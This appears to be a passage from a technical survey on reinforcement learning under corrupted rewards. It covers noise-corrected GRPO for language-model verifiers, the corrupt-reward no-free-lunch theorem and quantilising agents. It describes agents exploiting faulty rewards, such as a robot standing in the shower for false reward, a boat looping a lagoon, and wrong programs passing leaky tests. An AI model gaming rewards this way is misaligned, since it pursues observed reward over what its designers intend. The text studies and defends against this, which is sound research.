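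The vote must also pick the true reward. In the goal example with ρ− = 0.5, the vote at the goal would do no better than chance. The CartPole scores with estimated rates are puzzling for this reason. When 70 percent of the rewards are flipped, most observed rewards are −1 in every state. A task with a true reward of −1 and a 30 percent error rate would produce the same observations. The method must therefore have had some further information about which reward was true.

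Agents in Atari games rarely see exactly the same screen twice, so the researchers treated neighbouring frames as one state for voting. This grouping is a rough substitute for repeated visits to the same state and may explain some of the uneven results.

The vote can't detect fixed corruption, because the vote is unanimous and so the estimated error rate is zero. The method therefore doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which allows any form of corruption.

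### Continuous rewards

Many rewards, such as a robot's speed, can take any value in a range. An engineer can divide the range into intervals and treat each as one reward level, but narrow intervals require estimating many matrix entries, and wide ones make the reward less precise. Chen and colleagues avoid inverting a matrix by training a neural network, the distributional reward critic, to learn how the observed rewards are distributed in each situation.

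One model of random reward errors divides the reward range into intervals and assumes that each error moves a reward by a whole number of intervals. The probability of each move depends on the interval that contains the true reward, and the reward keeps its position within the interval. This model can provably approximate any random error within the reward range to an accuracy of one interval width.

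The critic takes the state, the action and the next state as input and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The method assumes that the most likely interval contains the true reward and moves every observed reward into it. Suppose the true reward is 7.3, the intervals are 1 wide, and the agent observes 7.3 in 60 percent of cases and 2.3 in the rest. A network that predicted the average, 5.3, would be wrong by 2. The most likely interval runs from 7 to 8, so the critic leaves 7.3 unchanged and moves 2.3 up by five intervals to 7.3. This recovers the true reward exactly, even if the errors would have changed the best policy.

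Cross-entropy, a common training loss for classifiers, treats all wrong intervals alike, however far off they are. Good rewards are rare early in training, and a critic trained with this loss tends to assign them to the most common interval. Chen and colleagues give more weight to observed rewards far from the critic's prediction. This raised the average score of the simulated robot HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127.

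The basic critic must be given the reward range and the number of intervals, but a general version estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and finds the number beyond which the loss stops rising, since further division then reveals no new variation. It estimates the range using only rewards from the last 20 rounds of training. Using all past rewards cut the noise-free score on HalfCheetah from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many poor rewards from early training kept the estimated maximum too low.

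Chen and colleagues ran 48 settings 50 times each, combining four simulated robots, three interval counts and four error rates. Both versions of the critic scored best or within 5 percent of the best in 44 settings. The HalfCheetah scores with ten intervals and half of the rewards altered were as follows:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with observed rewards | 948 |
| PPO with predicted average rewards | 1,166 |
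| PPO with surrogate rewards, matrix known | 763 |
| PPO with distributional reward critic | 2,278 |
| PPO with general version of the critic | 2,259 |

The surrogate reward did worse here than no correction, even though it used the true matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses only the observed reward, while their critic can pool evidence from similar states. The comparison is not quite even, because the surrogate method's results depend on a scaling factor that they did not tune for these robots.

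The critic fails when a wrong interval becomes the most likely one. With 70 percent of the rewards altered and 16 intervals, the true interval still contains 30 percent of the observed rewards and the others contain about 5 percent each. The critic scored about 2,250 on HalfCheetah in this setting. With six intervals, it scored −3. The wrong intervals then contain 14 percent each on average, and an uneven split can push one of them above 30 percent. The critic also needs the true reward to be deterministic, for much the same reason as the majority vote does. If an action truly succeeds 30 percent of the time, the most likely reward is 0, and the critic would change the reward for every success to 0.

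### Correcting a language model's verifier

Language models usually receive one reward per answer during training, so they cannot collect ρ+ repeatedly by prolonging an episode. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant. The factor J remains and weakens the signal from each answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that developers often reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit, but that this introduces errors. They propose two corrections.

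Their backward correction is the surrogate reward. It needs both error rates, and because it divides by J, it becomes very noisy when J is small. Their forward correction needs only ρ−. In the update, it gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ− and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − ρ−). A right answer then has an average weight of (1 − ρ−)ρ− − ρ−(1 − ρ−) = 0, and a wrong answer has an average weight of ρ+ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) = −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and since the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, right answers become more likely. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, which helps explain why it converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

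According to Gupta and Joshi, ρ− can be estimated during training by having a small language model recheck about 10 percent of the checker's rejections. When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based checker's reward did.

Both methods make the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because the normalisation would otherwise cancel it. For example, if a group of four answers has observed rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. Replacing 1 and 0 with the surrogates 2.25 and −0.25 gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the normalised rewards are the same.

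*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by changing the divisor. Misreporting adds variance to the rewards, so the ordinary divisor is the wrong size, by an amount that differs between questions. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.5, the update keeps 44 percent of its true strength on a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 27 percent on one it answers correctly 5 percent of the time, and 17 percent on one it answers correctly 95 percent of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues instead compute the variance of the surrogate rewards in each group, subtract the part that misreporting adds, and divide by the square root of the rest.

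El Mansouri and colleagues also correct Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Misreporting multiplies its expected update by J, and the surrogate reward restores the full size. The size matters because training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty offsets a weaker reward signal earlier, and the researchers prove that the final accuracy is then lower however long training continues. If the same error rates apply to every question, dividing the reward by J changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying the penalty by J. Lowering the penalty may therefore achieve part of the gain without separate estimates of the two error rates.

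The first test of the correction used Dr. GRPO with artificial errors at known rates. The figures are percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | ρ+, ρ− | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
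| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every case but recovered only part of the loss when J was 0.1. Llama did better with mild errors than with none, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect. Gupta and Joshi point out that the experiments left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points in a short test. El Mansouri and colleagues found that their correction still helped with the limit in place.

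For their tests with real reward models, they set aside a fifth of the training questions to estimate the error rates. They altered half of the correct answers, by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs, and counted how often the reward model misjudged the altered answers and the unaltered ones. These artificial mistakes may be easier to spot than a language model's own, in which case the estimate of ρ+ would be too low. The last two columns of the table below show the accuracy with Dr. GRPO before and after correction. APPS is a set of programming problems.

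| Reward model | ρ+, ρ− | J | Task | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22, 0.32 | 0.46 | GSM8K | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02, 0.39 | 0.59 | GSM8K | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.24 | APPS | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

One of their comparisons suggests caution about the smaller gains. With ordinary GRPO and the Llama3.1 reward model, Qwen's accuracy was 76.5 percent without correction, 72.8 percent with surrogate rewards and the ordinary divisor, and 79.1 percent with the full correction. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the divisor needs correcting too. But by their own argument, the normalisation cancels the effect of the surrogate rewards, so the 72.8 percent run should have matched the uncorrected one. The 3.7-point gap between these two equivalent methods is probably due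 to chance, and it is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full correction.

All of these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. They are less useful when errors depend on the answer's content. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes a similar mismatch in programming tasks, where an incomplete set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. If the average error rates are ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.1, a wrong program that always passes its tests gets a surrogate reward of 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12, so the correction slightly increases its reward.

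## The corrupt reward model and its no-free-lunch theorem

The corrections for random misreporting work because the errors follow the same rule in every state. In the corrupt reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues, the rule can differ from state to state. A cleaning robot's sensor might be accurate in the hall, stuck at 1 in the shower and inverted in the kitchen, and the robot doesn't know which room has which fault. If its designers can't rule out any pattern of faults, no method of learning from the observed rewards does well under all of them, however long the robot trains.

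### The model

Formally, a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, adds a corruption function C to an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Each state s has a true reward R(s) from a finite set of values between 0 and 1, and C turns it into the reward that the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

Where the sensor is accurate, C_s(r) = r. In the shower example, C_s(r) = 1 for every r. In the boat race example, C raises the reward on the loop through the lagoon and leaves it unchanged on most other routes. This C is deterministic, unlike the confusion matrix C of random misreporting, so it describes fixed corruption.

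Rewards in this model depend only on the state. This loses little generality, because a designer who wants to reward an action can include the latest action in the state. The corruption affects only the reward. The agent always knows which state it is in, so it can learn the transitions in the usual way.

A class of CRMDPs represents what the designers know. All members of the class have the same sets of states, actions and reward values. The designers list the transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions they consider possible, and each combination of the three is one environment in the class. The agent may know the class, but it does not know which environment it is in.

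A policy, in this setting, is a rule that looks at the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards and picks the next action, possibly at random. Q-learning counts as a single policy, complete with its tables and its exploration. Let G(μ, π) be the expected cumulative true reward that policy π collects in environment μ over t steps. The regret of π in μ is

Reg(μ, π) = max G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π)

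where the maximum runs over all policies π′. The worst-case regret of π is the largest such value over the class.

### The theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove the following as Theorem 11 of their paper. Suppose the possible reward values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, for example 0, 0.5 and 1, and suppose the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function on those values. Then for any policy, any starting state and any number of steps,

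worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

No policy can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the maximum possible. This holds for any transitions and however much memory or computing power the agent has. The even spacing is needed only to ensure that whenever r is a possible reward, 1 − r is too. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues note that they chose the range from 0 to 1 for simplicity and that their results hold more generally.

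The number of steps t can also be arbitrarily large. The maximum possible regret grows in proportion to t in any environment where the agent can stay in a good state or in a bad one, so half of that maximum is a fixed loss per step that more experience does not reduce. Under mean-zero noise, by contrast, a good algorithm's average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

### The proof

The proof pairs each environment with another in which everything good is bad and everything looks the same. Take any environment μ with transitions T, true reward function R and corruption function C. Its reversed twin, μ⁻, has the same transitions but the true reward function

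R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

and the corruption function

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The new corruption function undoes the reversal and then applies the old corruption. The class contains every reward function and every corruption function, so it also contains the twin.

In the twin, the agent observes

C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

which is exactly what it observes in μ. The transitions are the same too. A policy responds only to states and observed rewards, so it behaves identically in both environments and visits each state equally often on average.

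A visit to state s earns R(s) in μ and 1 − R(s) in the twin. The two amounts add up to 1, so over t steps every policy satisfies

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Now let M be the most that any policy can earn in μ, and m the least. The policy that earns only m in μ earns t − m in the twin, and no policy earns more there. If π earns G in μ, its regrets in the two environments are

in μ: M − G

in μ⁻: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

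and their sum is M − m. The term G has cancelled. Whatever true reward a policy gains in one environment, it loses in the other. The larger of two numbers is at least their mean, so in one of the two environments the regret of π is at least (M − m)/2.

The last step connects this number to the worst policy. M − m is the largest regret that any policy can have in μ. If μ is the environment where this difference is largest, M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have anywhere in the class, and π has at least half of it. (The paper's definition of regret counts the reward of the starting state and its proof does not. This makes no difference, because all policies start in the same state.)

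The grid experiment in which Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile has such a twin. In the twin, the tile Q-learning settled on really is worth 1, the tile showing 0.9 is worth 0.1, and the 23 tiles showing 0.1 are worth 0.9. Q-learning would behave identically and earn 0.9915 a step instead of 0.0085. An agent that stayed on the tile showing 0.9, which is the good tile in the original, would earn 0.1 a step.

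### Two rooms

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their robot in the shower. Whether the robot stays there because the observed reward is high or bakes cakes instead, the reward it observes for that choice may be corrupt.

Suppose the robot can choose at every step between the shower and the kitchen, and true rewards are 0 or 1. In both environments, the sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The sensor is accurate in environment A but inverted in environment B, where the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The table gives the regret over 100 steps, excluding the few steps a learning robot needs to explore.

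| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Q-learning with 10% random actions | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Three quarters of the time in the shower | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Equal time in both rooms | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always in the kitchen | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each row adds up to 100, as the proof requires. The class also contains environments in which both rooms are worth 0 or both are worth 1, where every policy has zero regret. The largest possible regret is 100, and splitting the time equally between the rooms reduces the worst-case regret to 50, so no theorem of this form could have a factor larger than one half.

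The robot can also toss a coin once to choose a room and stay there. This gives the same expected regret of 50, although the regret in any single run is 0 or 100. By this measure, learning from the observed reward is worse than ignoring it, because an agent that trusts its sensor comes close to the maximum regret in environment B, while the coin toss never exceeds half of the maximum on average.

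With more than two rooms, the lowest possible worst-case regret can be higher than the theorem's bound. Suppose there are ten rooms that all show 0, and the robot can move freely among them. The class includes ten environments, each with a different room worth 1 and the other nine worth 0. The robot can't tell these environments apart, so it behaves the same way in all of them, and at least one room gets no more than a tenth of its time. If that is the room worth 1, the regret over 100 steps is at least 90. Spending equal time in every room gives a regret of exactly 90, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 90 percent of the maximum. For n rooms, the share is 1 − 1/n. The theorem gives only one half because its proof compares environments two at a time.

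### What the proof needs

The proof uses the size of the class only to ensure that it contains the twin, so the theorem holds for any class that is closed under reversal, meaning that it contains the twin of each of its members. Such a class can be very small. Suppose the designers know that the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0, or the other way round, and that the sensor is either accurate in both rooms or inverted in both. This leaves four environments, which form two pairs of twins. The designers have ruled out almost every fault, yet the robot still can't do better than half of the maximum regret. In terms of Youden's index, they know only that J is either 1 or −1.

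Excluding twins is necessary for learning, but it may not be enough. Suppose the robot also has a charging dock, and the designers have verified that the dock is worth 0 and that its sensor works. The restricted class is no longer closed under reversal, because in a twin the dock would be worth 1 and its sensor would be inverted. But the robot's choice between the shower and the kitchen is as hard as before. The agent needs information that distinguishes environments where the best choice differs, and a reliable reading in the dock does not provide it.

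An assumption can also reduce how much environments differ while leaving them indistinguishable, and the same reasoning then gives a smaller unavoidable error. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves such a result for an adversary who replaces each reward with probability ε. The proof uses two environments, each with one state and one action, so the agent only has to estimate the average true reward. The adversary's replacements make the two environments look identical, so any estimate is wrong by an amount of order √ε in at least one of them.

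For ε = 0.01, such a pair could consist of one environment where the true reward is always 0 and a second where it is 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.1. In the second environment, the adversary replaces 1 percent of the rewards with 0, which reduces the probability of observing 10 to 0.0099. In the first, the adversary also replaces 1 percent of the rewards, using 10 in 99 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, so the probability of observing 10 is again 0.0099. No amount of data can then show whether the true average is 0 or 0.1. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in both environments.

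### Equal averages and the older theorem

A designer who finds the worst case too pessimistic may compare policies by their average true reward instead. Suppose that, before the robot starts, the designer considers every environment exactly as likely as its twin. A policy's true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so its average over the pair is t/2. This holds for every pair and every policy, so standing in the shower, baking cakes and acting at random all have the same expected true reward, and this designer has no reason to prefer one to another.

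The theorem's name refers to a similar earlier result. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied algorithms that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by measuring it at one point after another. The function has finitely many points and possible values, and they counted only measurements at new points. Averaged over all possible functions, every algorithm performs equally well, so an algorithm that looks for a maximum by moving uphill does no better on average than one that moves downhill.

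The eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points show why. Suppose the algorithm measures the first point and finds 0. Each of the other two points has the value 1 in two of the four remaining functions, so the measurement gives no information about where to look next. The same would be true of any other result.

The two theorems differ in what information is missing. Wolpert and Macready's algorithms receive accurate measurements and lack information only about the points they have not yet measured, so an algorithm that measures every point is certain to have found the maximum. In a CRMDP, the agent can visit every state many times and still not know the true reward of any of them.

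The two theorems also rely on different symmetries. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function among the points gives another function in the set. Take two functions on three points, one with the values 0, 0, 1 and the other with the values 1, 1, 0. Each has a 1 where the other has a 0, but the set is not closed under permutation because it lacks 0, 1, 0. A search algorithm that knows the set needs at most two measurements to find a 1. But if these functions are the possible true rewards of three rooms, and the observed rewards are the same in both cases, the robot can never find out which function is correct.

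Igel and Toussaint add that sets closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all sets of functions, and that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. Closure under reversal is similarly implausible for many real sensors. For example, one of the 25 tiles is corrupt in the original grid and 24 are corrupt in its twin, so a designer who trusts the sensor in most places has already ruled out the twin.

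Algorithms with the same average performance can also have different worst cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many, so that their averages match. In the two-room example, always choosing the shower and dividing the time equally have the same expected reward if environments A and B are equally likely, but the worst-case regret is 100 for the first strategy and 50 for the second.

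### Random agents

Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is true on average if each environment is as likely as its twin, but not for worst-case regret, which is the subject of the theorem.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, a kitchen and a shower, and has ten actions. In either room, one action leads to the kitchen and the other nine lead to the shower. If the robot picks its actions uniformly at random, it spends 90 percent of its time in the shower. Its regret per step is 0.1 if only the shower gives reward and 0.9 if only the kitchen does, so its worst-case regret is close to the maximum of 1.

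A robot that takes the kitchen action half the time divides its time equally between the rooms and has a worst-case regret of 0.5. It needs to know where the actions lead, but it can learn this from experience because corruption affects only the rewards. It clearly outperforms the random agent without any assumption about how the rewards are corrupted.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar environment, in which all but one of the actions lead to a corrupt state, and use it to show that common ways of exploring at random end up in that state most of the time. Randomness protects the agent here only if it is across states, not just across actions. The two kinds of randomness coincide when every state has exactly one action leading to each room, as with the ten rooms above, and there no agent does better in the worst case than the uniformly random one.

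### Is the result surprising?

One could object that the theorem proves very little, because if any corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one and nobody can learn from it. Everitt and colleagues agree that the result is unsurprising for this reason, and write that it should encourage researchers to state precisely how observed and true rewards are related.

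Counting the environments makes the objection precise. With two rooms and rewards of 0 or 1, there are four possible true reward functions. The sensor in each room can be accurate, inverted, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so there are 16 sensor combinations and, if the transitions are known, 64 environments. Suppose the robot observes 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. This fits 16 of the 64 environments, four for each true reward function. If all the environments were equally likely beforehand, the observation does not change the robot's beliefs about the true reward.

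The theorem is still useful for testing proposed remedies. An engineer can take any environment in which a method is supposed to work, reverse its true rewards, and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. If none of the method's assumptions rules out this new environment, the method cannot work in both. This also applies to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, since it receives the same evidence in both environments.

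A limit on the number of corrupt states passes this part of the test. When rewards are 0 or 1, every state is corrupt in exactly one of the two twins, so the twins can't both have fewer than half of their states corrupt. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) gives the theorem as its reason for looking for solvable classes of problems, and assumes that true rewards vary smoothly between neighbouring states while corrupt ones stand out.

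The assumption also has to be specific. Wolpert and Macready argue that in optimisation, a problem's structure gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another unless the user knows the structure and uses it to make the choice. Similarly, being confident that a sensor's faults follow some pattern doesn't help unless the robot has some information about the pattern.

In optimisation, a general preference for simple explanations helps only a little in getting around this. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. They proved that some algorithms then do better than others on average, but that no computable algorithm can do much better than random search.

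When rewards are corrupt, a preference for simpler explanations can favour the wrong one. The simplest explanation of any set of observed rewards is usually that they are all correct, and a robot that assumes this will stand in the shower to collect the false reward. The assumption lets the robot choose between the twin environments, but acting on it is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) develops this problem for agents that infer what people want from what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, such an agent has to infer both a person's reward function and the planner, the paper's term for the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. The behaviour corresponds to the observed reward, and the planner to the corruption function. If any planner is possible,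 any reward function fits any behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and plan well, or may hate stairs and consistently choose what they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the agent adopts, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the policy at least half of the maximum regret. They too call such a result unsurprising when there are no assumptions about the planner. Their main contribution is to argue that a preference for simplicity does not remove the problem. For any plausible account of a person, the account with the opposite reward function and the opposite planner is about equally complex. Some degenerate accounts are simpler than the plausible one, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. They conclude that the agent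 needs assumptions about people's values or reasoning that it cannot get from observing behaviour.

### Why known error rates escape the theorem

The success of surrogate rewards is consistent with the theorem because the agent has information about the confusion matrix. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* instead gives the reason that the errors come from a random process, but randomness alone is not enough. The theorem's proof still works when a state's observed reward is random, as long as the twin produces the same observations with the same probabilities.

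Reversing the true rewards swaps the two rows of the matrix for rewards of 0 and 1. The false positive rate becomes 1 − ρ−, the false negative rate becomes 1 − ρ+, and J becomes −J. If a sensor has ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, its twin has rates of 0.7 and 0.9, and J changes from 0.6 to −0.6. Knowing that the rates are 0.1 and 0.3 therefore rules out the twin. When J = 0, however, swapping the rows leaves the matrix unchanged, so the twin has the same error rates and the theorem applies again. The matrix also has no inverse in this case, so the surrogate reward does not exist.

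When the error rates are unknown, the method relies on a majority vote. For rewards of 0 and 1, this means assuming that both error rates are below one half. The twin's rates are then both above one half, so the assumption excludes it. The data could not be used to exclude the twin, because it would have produced the same data.

The paper mentions an adversary who reverses the reward as a case its noise model covers. This is true if the agent knows about the reversal. Both error rates are 1, J is −1, and the surrogate reward 1 − r̂ recovers the true reward exactly. But an agent that has to estimate the rates by majority vote would find no errors and learn to do the opposite of what its designers want.

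The assumption that all states share one confusion matrix also lets the robot use the true reward of one state to infer the rewards of others. Suppose the true rewards are deterministic and the robot sees a 1 on 10 percent of its visits to some rooms and on 70 percent of its visits to others. The rates are either 0.1 and 0.3 or, in the twin, 0.7 and 0.9. If the robot then learns that its charging dock is worth 0, and the dock shows a 1 on 10 percent of visits, it knows that ρ+ is 0.1 and can work out the true reward of every other room. In a CRMDP with arbitrary corruption, it would learn only the true reward of the dock.

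## Environments with few corrupt states

Designers can usually rule out the extreme case of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which any reading might be false. They may have tested a robot's sensors in the laboratory, or know that only a few damp rooms could make them misread. Everitt and colleagues study what an agent can achieve when few states are corrupt. An agent that heads for the state it considers best can still come close to the maximum regret, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. An agent that chooses at random among many states with high observed reward does much better if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

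### The assumptions

The designers divide the states into safe and risky ones. They guarantee that the observed reward is correct in every safe state and wrong in at most q risky states, but they don't know which risky states have wrong rewards. An error can be any size, so the observed reward in the shower may be 1 when the true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but all four of their opening examples violate this.

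Three more assumptions make the environment easy:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- Every state has an action that keeps the agent there.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ.

The last assumption implies that at least half of the risky states are worth 1/2 or more, and at least a third are worth 2/3 or more. Without it, a single state might hold all the reward, and if that state were corrupt and had an observed reward of 0, the agent could not find it. Everitt and colleagues concede that outside toy problems, an agent can rarely stay in whichever state it likes. They defend the assumption about high rewards more firmly, arguing that even where rewards are sparse, there are usually many ways to earn them.

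### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that know the class of possible environments and start with a prior probability for each one. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, much as Q-learning does. The CR agent maximises expected true reward, so it avoids a state with a high observed reward if it concludes that the state is probably corrupt.

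One might expect the CR agent to do well when few states are corrupt. According to Theorem 16, however, some classes of environments satisfy all the assumptions and still give both agents a worst-case regret per step that approaches

1 − 1/n

where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99.

For example, suppose a house has five risky rooms. A robot can move directly from any room to any other, and at most two rooms are corrupt.

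| Room | Observed reward | True reward, accurate house | True reward, swapped house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Study | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bedroom | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both houses have the same five true rewards in a different order, so high rewards are equally common in both. The RL agent goes to the shower because the observed reward there is 1. In the swapped house, the shower's true reward is 0.2 per step and the hall's is 1, so the agent's regret is 0.8 per step, which is 1 − 1/5.

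The CR agent's choice depends on its prior, but the proof shows that a bad environment exists for almost any prior. The possible rewards are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and at least one risky state has an observed reward of 1/n.

1. Once the agent has visited every state, further visits tell it nothing new about the rewards. It settles on the state with the highest expected true reward, s*. (The proof needs a prior that makes one state strictly better than the rest, which all but a negligible share of priors do.)
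2. Suppose s* shows the lowest reward, 1/n. Then the class includes an environment with no corruption, where s* really is worth 1/n and another state is worth 1.
3. Suppose s* shows more than 1/n. Take a state that shows 1/n, and consider the environment where that state is worth 1, s* is worth 1/n and all other readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt and high rewards are still common, so this environment belongs to the class too.
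4. In either case the agent sees the same rewards as before, stays in s* and earns 1/n a step. The best policy earns 1.

Giving corruption more weight in the prior only changes which house the robot chooses badly in. If the robot assigns 10 percent to the swapped house and 90 percent to the accurate house, it expects a reward of 0.92 per step from the shower and goes there. If it assigns 50 percent to each, it expects 0.6 from the shower, 0.6 from the hall and 0.8 from the bedroom, so it chooses the bedroom. But the class also contains a house where the bedroom is worth 0.2 and the hall is worth 1, so the bedroom is a bad choice there.

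This is a worst-case result. If the prior matches the real frequency of each kind of house, no agent earns more on average than the CR agent, by definition. But experience can't correct a wrong prior, because the swapped house produces the same readings as the accurate one. A robot that starts 90 percent sure that the house is accurate will still be 90 percent sure after a million visits to the shower. Observed rewards are useful evidence only to the extent that the agent already knows how they relate to true rewards, or can learn this from another source.

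### Choosing at random among good states

Each of these agents fails because it commits to a single state. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a more cautious kind of agent, the quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how good each one is, and picks at random from the top share p of the distribution.

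MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's guarantee. Whatever harm the utility estimate overlooks, the expected harm from using the quantiliser is at most 1/p times that from using the trusted distribution, because the quantiliser makes no action more than 1/p times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If people take some disastrous action once in 10,000 choices, a quantiliser with p = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000. Among strategies that guarantee this limit, quantilisation gives the highest expected utility.

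Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to corrupt rewards. Their quantilising agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state, with equal probability, from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. It goes to that state and stays there.

In the five-room house with a threshold of 0.4, the agent picks any room but the hall. It earns an average of 0.5 a step in the swapped house, so its regret falls from 0.8 to 0.5. In the accurate house, however, its regret is 0.3, compared with zero for the RL agent.

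Theorem 23 gives a general bound. Suppose for simplicity that all |S| states are risky, and let N be the number of states that show at least δ. At most q of these are corrupt, and in the worst case they are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. Since the agent chooses evenly among the N states, its expected true reward per step is at least

δ(1 − q/N)

High rewards are common, so N is at least (1 − δ)|S|. Writing x for q/|S|, the largest possible share of corrupt states, the expected reward is at least

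δ(1 − x/(1 − δ))

A low threshold admits poor states, and a high one leaves too few good states to outnumber the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives (1 − δ)² = x, so the best threshold is

δ = 1 − √(q/|S|)

With this threshold the expected reward is at least (1 − √x)². No policy can earn more than 1 a step, so in the long run

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

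(The step from N to (1 − δ)|S| applies an assumption about true rewards to observed ones. The bound survives, because every good state that corruption hides uses up one of the q errors and leaves fewer to make bad states look good.)

| Largest share of corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% (1 in 25) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
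| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When 1 state in 25 is corrupt, the agent accepts states worth 0.8 instead of 1 and has up to a 20 percent chance of picking a corrupt state. Its expected reward is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The bound on its regret shrinks only with the square root of the share of corrupt states, so a tenfold reduction in that share cuts the bound to about a third.

The result also holds when the rewards are noisy. In that case, the agent visits every state many times and averages the readings before applying the threshold.

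### What the randomness protects against

Acting at random improves the worst case. Everitt and colleagues compare this to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that usually takes about n log n steps for n items but about n² for certain unlucky orders. Shuffling gains nothing if the order is already random, but it protects against someone who supplies an unlucky order on purpose.

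Likewise, if corruption were no more likely in the state that looks best than in any other, the agent could go to that state with a q/|S| risk that it is corrupt. But the shower and the lagoon look best because of the error itself. This can happen without an adversary placing the errors, because an agent that searches for the highest observed reward finds the largest overestimates, just as Q-learning does when it takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

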